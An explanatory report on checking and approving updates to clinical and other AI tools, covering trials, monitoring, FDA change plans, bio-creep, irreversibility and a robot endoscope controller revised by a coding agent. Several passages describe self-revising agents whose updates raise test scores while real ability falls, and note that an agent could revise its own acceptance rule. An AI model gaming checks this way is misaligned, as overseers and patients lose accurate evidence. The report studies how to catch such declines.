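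The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening didn't detect and that was found before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method non-inferior if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The data narrowly ruled this out, but didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and didn't wrongly recall more women.

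Enrolment ran from April 2021 to December 2022, and the result appeared in January 2026. Much of the wait was unavoidable, because an interval cancer can take two years to appear. Hernström and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening and 44% fewer readings by radiologists. But the additional cancers could include harmless tumours, so the detection rate is a weaker surrogate for lives saved than the rate of interval cancers. Measuring the effect on deaths from breast cancer would take even longer.

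The trial used the software Transpara 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). It doesn't directly cover the newer versions that the software's maker has since released. A version that scores images differently may send different women to a single radiologist. The company could run a new version on the trial's stored images and check how it classifies those from women who later had interval cancers. That would provide useful evidence at little cost, but there are only about 175 such women, and the images can't show whether a radiologist would have looked harder with the new version's advice. Repeating the trial would take another 100,000 women, and the company would probably have released a newer version by the time it ended.

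### After release

Few changes will ever have a trial like MASAI, so much of the evidence about a new version comes from the first patients it is used on. A hospital can start with one ward and add others if nothing goes wrong. With 430 patients on each version, it has an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in complications from 5% to 10%. It would almost certainly miss a rise to 6%, which is only about four extra cases.

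Hospitals continue monitoring after every ward has the new version, and the simplest measurements are often the most useful. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Anyone counting alerts could see within days that something had changed. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

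Someone had to examine the cases to determine how many of the extra alerts were false. The count alone wasn't enough, because COVID-19 patients were severely ill and many looked much like patients with sepsis.

### Changes that regulators approve in advance

For years, US regulators mostly approved AI tools as fixed products, and a significant change required a new application. In December 2022 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes together with the device. The FDA asks for a three-part plan in its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

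The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. For a sepsis alert, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the model each year on the same kinds of data and keep the option of setting the threshold anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and which results each change must achieve. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

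Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The ordinary rules still apply to changes that the plan doesn't describe, changes that miss their targets, and changes of purpose, such as using an alert meant for adults on children. Under those rules, the manufacturer must make a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

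This suits an agent that adjusts a threshold or retrains a model within limits. It fits MedRSI badly, because nobody could have listed its 16 tools before it invented them. A manufacturer might describe a class of tools and a strict test for each, but the FDA asks for specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and a plan to accept any tool that passes is hardly specific. An agent that revises its own acceptance rule would fit even less well, since the rule is part of what the FDA approved.

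The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 43 exempts changes to a system that keeps learning after its release, if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the documents for the original assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

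### Ten small losses

A plan that approves changes in advance still needs a rule for accepting each one, and a rule that looks cautious for one update can allow a large decline over many. Suppose a tool starts at 85% accuracy, and each update may be up to one point worse than the version before it. After ten updates, accuracy could be 75%, although every update passed. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, where a series of new drugs, each "not much worse" than the last, ends with one that barely works. At MASAI's margin, three successive versions could each cause 20% more interval cancers than the last, for a total increase of 73%.

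A properly run statistical test makes the worst case unlikely when there are only a few updates. With a 5% error rate, an update that is exactly one point worse passes one time in twenty. But over 200 such proposals, about ten would pass, and the tool would still lose ten points. Updates with smaller losses pass more often. In a test of 12,400 cases where the two versions disagree on 5% of them, an update that is half a point worse passes about 80% of the time. After ten such proposals, the tool would lose about four points.

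Comparing each new version with the original rather than the previous one keeps performance from sliding far below the starting point, but it allows a tool to lose its improvements. If the test allows a one-point drop from the original, a tool that has improved from 85% to 92% could fall to 84% in one update and still pass.

*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) treats the approval of successive modifications as a long series of tests with a shared error budget. One policy limits the expected number of bad approvals. The other limits the proportion of approvals that are bad, and it distinguishes versions good enough to use from those good enough to become a benchmark for later ones. Both use alpha-investing, in which each test uses part of the budget and a success restores some of it, so later tests are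 less strict than they would be with a budget that only shrinks. Both policies can also check a candidate repeatedly as data accumulate, as the betting test does.

In simulations, policies without such limits regularly let accuracy decline. The two new policies controlled the decline and still approved most of the useful updates. However, the guarantees assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. If either changes, a new version may look worse only because its test patients were sicker, so the old version has to be run on the same patients. The policies also need correct labels for every test, and a clinical tool in use can distort those labels.

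### Should a clinical tool stay locked?

The best argument for locking a tool is that evidence then accumulates about a single version. MASAI's results apply to a particular version, and a clinic that still uses that version can rely on them. Nurses learn when to trust an alert that behaves the same way every week. If a patient comes to harm, investigators know which software was running. Locking also prevents bio-creep. AI-made updates have yet to benefit patients, since Pythia's revisions made it worse and MedRSI's and MedForge-RSI's gains have been measured only on stored data.

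But patients and equipment can still change after the software is locked. Epic's model became a nuisance during the pandemic without anyone changing it, and the kidney model failed after the images changed format. The frozen detector in Chen and Feng's study was only 59% accurate on distorted images. A locked tool can therefore decline as much as a badly updated one, and acceptance tests won't prevent this because they are run only when someone proposes a change.

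Too much caution about updates can also preserve a mistake. Chen and Feng limited how many changes their system could accept. The system accepted a harmful entry in the first round, and the limit then blocked the corrections that would have repaired it. Final accuracy fell by 24 points.

There is a strong case for an update when a hospital replaces its scanners and a tool starts to fail, because the cause is known and a silent trial can check the repair within weeks. The case is much weaker when an agent revises a working tool every week for slightly higher scores, because nobody has identified a problem that would justify replacing a version that has been tested. If a hospital allows such updates, it can keep the locked version running silently on the same patients. If the two versions' outputs grew further apart, staff would at least know that the tool they are using no longer behaves like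 the one that was tested.

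## How should delay and irreversibility change the amount of checking?

How much checking an update needs depends largely on how many people it can affect before anyone discovers that it does harm. A fault in a website may last an hour, but one in a clinical tool may last for months and harm patients who won't be cured by correcting the tool.

### Harm before detection

A simple model of the expected harm from a faulty change is

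uses per day × days until detection × added harm per use.

Suppose the online shop sends 1% of its million daily requests to a new version. A fault in that version makes an extra 0.1% of those requests fail, and engineers find it in an hour. The new version receives about 417 requests in that hour, so the fault causes about 0.4 failures on average. Now suppose a group of hospitals changes a tool that affects 200 patients a day. The change harms an extra 0.1% of them, and the hospitals take 90 days to find out. By then the change has affected 18,000 patients and harmed an extra 18.

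How much of this harm lasts depends on whether it can be reversed. A customer can usually resend a failed request, so almost none of the harm in the shop example lasts. If a third of the 18 patients never fully recover, six people suffer lasting harm. The model counts a failed request and an injured patient as one unit each, so its users still have to decide how much worse the injury is.

The time until detection depends partly on how many failures people need to see. With 0.4 failures expected in an hour, there is a 66% chance that none occurs, so the shop's engineers probably couldn't find this fault so quickly by watching for failures. By the formula for staged releases, a monitor needs about 9p/d² uses to notice a rise of d above a normal failure rate p. The fault will have caused 9p/d extra failures by then. If people learn each outcome L days after the use, and the change has u uses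 a day, the expected harm before detection is

u × d × L + 9p/d.

Here u × d × L is the harm done while people wait for outcomes, and 9p/d is the harm done before the extra failures stand out from chance. If p and d are both 0.1%, the results are:

| Release | Uses per day | Wait for each outcome | Time to detection | Extra failures or injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, 1% of requests | 10,000 | Almost none | 22 hours | 9 |
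| Shop, all requests | 1,000,000 | Almost none | 13 minutes | 9 |
| Hospitals, all patients | 200 | 45 days | 90 days | 18 |
| Hospitals, a tenth of patients | 20 | 45 days | 495 days | 10 |

A smaller release reduces only the harm done during the wait for outcomes. In this example it spares eight patients, but the hospitals need more than a year longer to find the fault. For the shop, a 1% release doesn't reduce the harm from this fault, but it does limit the harm from severe ones. If every request fails and the monitor takes a minute to react, about 7 requests fail in a 1% release and about 700 in a full one.

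The model also gives a rough value for extra testing. If 5% of changes contain a fault like this one and an extra test would catch 80% of those faults, the test prevents an average of 0.36 failed requests per change at the shop and 0.72 injuries per change at the hospitals. The shop could hardly justify an hour of an engineer's time to prevent that, but the hospitals could justify weeks of work.

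Small releases can do more harm than large ones. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe this problem at LinkedIn, where a typical change went through four stages of about six days each. They consider a change that lowers revenue by 1%. Releasing it to 10% of users for two weeks costs 1.4% of a day's revenue without revealing the loss, while releasing it to 50% for two days costs 1% and reveals it.

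Xu and colleagues' rule for the early stages of a release allows a 20% chance of widening one that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of wrongly judging a safe one too risky. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the release widens. They accept these error rates because LinkedIn can identify bad changes quickly. A hospital that waits 45 days for each outcome has good reason to reverse the two rates and to stop when the evidence is unclear.

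### Changed outcomes that average out

A saved copy of the old version lets people stop further harm. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) tested what such a copy restores in an AI agent that handles simulated airline customers. Restoring the saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, within normal variation between runs. When they hid the old prompt and had a model write a change to reverse the update, its three attempts left about 16% of task outcomes different from the original's, beyond normal variation.

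Wang and Qi also tested three approved prompt changes on 50 tasks. On average, each altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Across the three, 18 outcomes changed from failure to success and 20 from success to failure, so the average success rate barely changed. A monitor that tracked only the average would have missed nearly all of these changes. Restoring the old prompt would not have helped customers who had already received a worse result.

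Wang and Qi propose that a change should go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how well its automated judge agrees with a trusted check. They drew the rule from one company's platform and tested it only on prompt edits. The rule also doesn't consider how often a change will be used or how long an error will take to notice. An edit could meet both conditions and still lead an agent to issue thousands of wrong refunds before anyone noticed, so the company also needs to limit how many times an edit is used before its results are checked.

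### Twenty-six unresolved changes

The model so far covers one change at a time. If an agent changes a clinical tool every week and the hospital needs 26 weeks to learn the outcome of each change, the outcomes of about 26 changes are unknown at any time. If each change has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, there is a 74% chance that at least one of those 26 is harmful.

When deaths rise in week 40, the hospital can't tell which change is responsible, or whether several are harmful only in combination. Later changes also build on earlier ones. The agent may have written the week 20 change to correct a side effect of the week 15 change, so removing only the earlier one creates a version that nobody has tested. Restoring the version from before all 26 changes discards the useful ones too.

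Early tests may not reveal a decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every accepted update can raise a program's score on a test with a time limit while the number of tasks it can eventually solve falls. For example, suppose a program can solve all 20 of its tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and unable to solve another of the slow ones. After ten updates, its score has risen from 0 to 10, but the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. Similarly, a hospital that judges each change by survival at 30 days could accept changes that improve that measure but increase deaths in the fourth month.

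The simplest response is to adopt changes more slowly. If the hospital makes one change every 26 weeks, it learns the result of each before making the next. But it can then adopt only two a year, so it has to choose them carefully.

Batching puts half a year's changes into one release, which the hospital tests as a whole. This tests the combination that patients will encounter, which matters because changes that pass separately can do harm together, as happened in MedForge-RSI. But a harmful change can go unnoticed among useful ones. If a single change makes the batch do badly, the hospital can find it by repeatedly halving the list of possible causes. With 26 changes, that takes up to five rounds of 26 weeks each, or two and a half years.

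A trial can test all 26 changes at once by switching each one on or off at random for each patient. About half the patients then get any given change, and the other 25 changes are balanced on average between those who get it and those who don't. Every patient contributes to all 26 comparisons, so the trial needs roughly as many patients as a trial of one change. This works only if the changes can operate separately and don't affect one another much. Any of the 325 pairs might interact, and some of the roughly 67 million possible combinations could be dangerous. The method suits small, separate settings, such as the wording and colour of an alert, better than successive revisions of one model.

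Early proxies shorten the wait for a first result. *Work Agents* (2026) describes DMRL, a system that edits an advertising agent's instructions using online outcomes and estimates of longer-term effects. With a proxy that takes two weeks, a hospital would have only two changes awaiting a first result, but 26 would still be awaiting the outcome it cares about. A proxy can also mislead, but the later outcomes can be used to check it. If the versions that scored better on the proxy do no better for patients, the hospital should stop relying on it.

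The hospital can also keep a small random group of patients on the version from before the changes. This shows whether the changes have helped overall and preserves a working version to return to, but it doesn't show which change is at fault. A small group also makes the comparison less precise. Xu and colleagues explain that the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], where q is the share of people in one of the two groups. With 5% of patients on the old version, the hospital needs about five times as many patients in total as with an equal split for the same precision.

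Adopting changes more slowly and keeping the old version is probably the safest combination for a tool that affects treatment, because both work even when changes interact.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and nobody can restore it afterwards. They showed that even someone indifferent to risk should count the loss of future choices against developing it now, because waiting keeps both options open until more information arrives.

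The soil bacterium redesigned by an AI agent is a similar case. Suppose it has a 70% chance of bringing farmers €10 million a year for ten years and a 30% chance of costing them the same amount. A one-year trial at an isolated site would show which is true. Releasing the bacterium immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or €40 million. Running the trial first and releasing the bacterium only if it is beneficial has an expected value of 0.7 × 90, or €63 million, since the trial uses up one of the ten years. Waiting is therefore better, even though immediate release would also be beneficial on average.

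If people could recall the bacterium after a year, they would do better to release it immediately. The expected value would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10, or €67 million, because a bad release would cause only one year of losses. Waiting also has no value if people learn nothing from it. Releasing the irreversible version a year later with the same odds is worth €36 million, less than releasing it immediately.

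Pu and colleagues recommend stronger outside evidence for changes that are less reversible or affect more people. That is good advice for the bacterium, but withholding a change can also cause irreversible harm. If the hospitals' change prevented an injury in one patient per 1,000 instead of causing one, a 90-day delay would result in 18 injuries that the change would have prevented. Those injuries would be as serious as the 18 caused by a faulty change, but probably nobody would trace them to the delay.

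Strict acceptance rules can also slow learning. Luo and colleagues describe a synthetic robot-pushing study by Ma and Wu in which a very cautious rule accepted none of the proposed updates. In separate runs, a robot that adopted every update learned better than one using either of two acceptance rules. But Luo and colleagues cite another simulated study in which accepting every revision made a robot agent worse within a few rounds. Accepting only revisions that outperformed the current version raised the agent's success rate from 51% to 67%. Neither study measured the harm that bad updates might do outside a simulation.

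Waiting is better when adopting a bad change would cause severe harm or harm that people couldn't stop, provided the wait is likely to produce evidence that could change the decision. Adopting is better when the current version is already doing serious harm and people can quickly withdraw the new one if it turns out to be worse. For example, a shop shouldn't spend a month comparing repairs for a security flaw while its customers are losing money because of it.

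Many clinical changes fall between these cases, and a randomised trial lets hospitals avoid choosing one course for everyone. If half the patients get the new version for 90 days and it changes the outcome for one in 1,000 of them, nine people are harmed if the change is bad, or nine others miss its benefit if it is good. Making the wrong decision for everyone would affect twice as many people. The trial also produces evidence for the next decision.

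### Which methods transfer between domains?

Random assignment, held-out tests and concurrent controls transfer well because they don't depend on what the change does. A simple test of automated judges also transfers. Wang and Qi removed the information a judge was supposed to assess and checked whether its score changed. Their platform's own judge was meant to penalise training data dominated by a few tasks. It gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and the same score when they removed all mention of the imbalance. A hospital could test an AI reviewer of scan reports the same way, by deleting the findings it is supposed to check.

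Shadow traffic in software resembles a silent trial in medicine, but it often shows more about whether a change works. A shop can compare the amounts that two payment routines would charge, and calculating the charge is most of what such a routine does. A silent trial of a sepsis alert leaves out how nurses react, and the alert's benefit depends on their reaction.

*When Better Gets Worse* (2026) examines how a change that looks better on a proxy may not stay better once it is in use and its surroundings respond to it. Its simulations include driving among cars that react. A robot controller can change its own surroundings too, because its movements determine what its sensors detect next. If a new controller runs silently while the old one moves the robot, the new one is never tested on the results of its own movements.

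A staged software release resembles a staged clinical rollout, but hospitals have far fewer cases and wait longer for results. A one per cent stage covers 10,000 requests a day at a shop that handles a million, but only two patients in a hospital group of 200. The shop can also assign customers at random, whereas hospitals often introduce a tool ward by ward, and the wards differ. Randomising the order in which wards get the tool makes the comparison fairer. If outcomes take 45 days and the hospital waits for them at each of four stages, the rollout takes at least 180 days. Even after a rollback, nurses who learned to ignore the new version's false alarms may keep ignoring the old version's alerts.

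Runtime guards carry over to other fields only where a machine can measure the danger immediately and has a safe fallback. A drug pump can block any dose above a fixed limit, whatever an AI system recommends. But a guard that stops treatment altogether may be dangerous, because for some patients no treatment is the worst option.

### EndoRSI

In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to revise the controller of a motorised endoscope, a thin, flexible tube with a camera that doctors use to look inside the body. The robot had to pass the endoscope's tip through a 10-millimetre hole in a silicone phantom, which stands in for part of the body. The agent worked only between trials and had no access to the camera or motors while the robot was running. A person authorised each trial, recorded the result and could stop the robot at any time.

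The researchers first suggested that the robot line up with the hole and then advance. The agent checked this idea against recordings of two simpler tasks, following a target in a pig's stomach and moving through a model colon. In the colon recordings, the endoscope moved forward mainly when it was bending very little. The agent therefore wrote a rule to push forward after four consecutive predictions of little bending. The rule worked as intended in a replay of the old data.

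The robot failed in all 16 attempts on the phantom, and the operator had to make an emergency stop each time. It typically lunged forward within 0.15 seconds. The recordings contained no examples of a robot switching abruptly from one skill to the other, and the rule had no way to stop on contact. Testing on silicone revealed a dangerous fault that past data had not shown, without putting a patient at risk.

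The researchers then asked for a controller that could learn to stop. Its four generations succeeded in 2, 8, 14 and 17 of 21 attempts. The overall improvement is too large to be luck, but the last step, from 14 to 17, could easily be luck. If the third and fourth generations were equally good, the fourth would still lead by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

The agent trained the second generation on the first generation's two successful attempts. For the third and fourth, it also used failed attempts as examples of when to stop moving forward. A separate controller that learned only from its own successes never succeeded more than 3 times in 21 attempts. But Ng and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't show how much the failed attempts helped, because the two controllers had different training examples, instructions and motor settings.

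The final controller also succeeded on windpipes from slaughtered pigs, in all 21 attempts on three windpipes and in 16 of 21 on three others. In the second set, the other automatic controllers succeeded in between 2 and 7 attempts. Two people steering the endoscope by remote control, one of them a novice, each succeeded in all 21 attempts.

These trials are weak evidence of how the system would perform in patients. Living tissue moves, bleeds and reacts to pressure, and a windpipe on a bench doesn't need to let air through. An attempt counted as a success if the tip reached its target without an emergency stop, so a success doesn't show that the tissue was unharmed. Some injuries take hours or days to become apparent, but the agent gets its feedback at the end of each attempt, too early to reflect them.

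The sample is also small for a safety claim. The fourth generation needed no emergency stops in 21 attempts on the phantom, but this gives 95% confidence only that it would need one in fewer than about one attempt in seven. To show that serious injuries occur in fewer than one procedure in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 procedures without a serious injury. If the agent then produced a fifth generation, those procedures would have tested only the previous controller.
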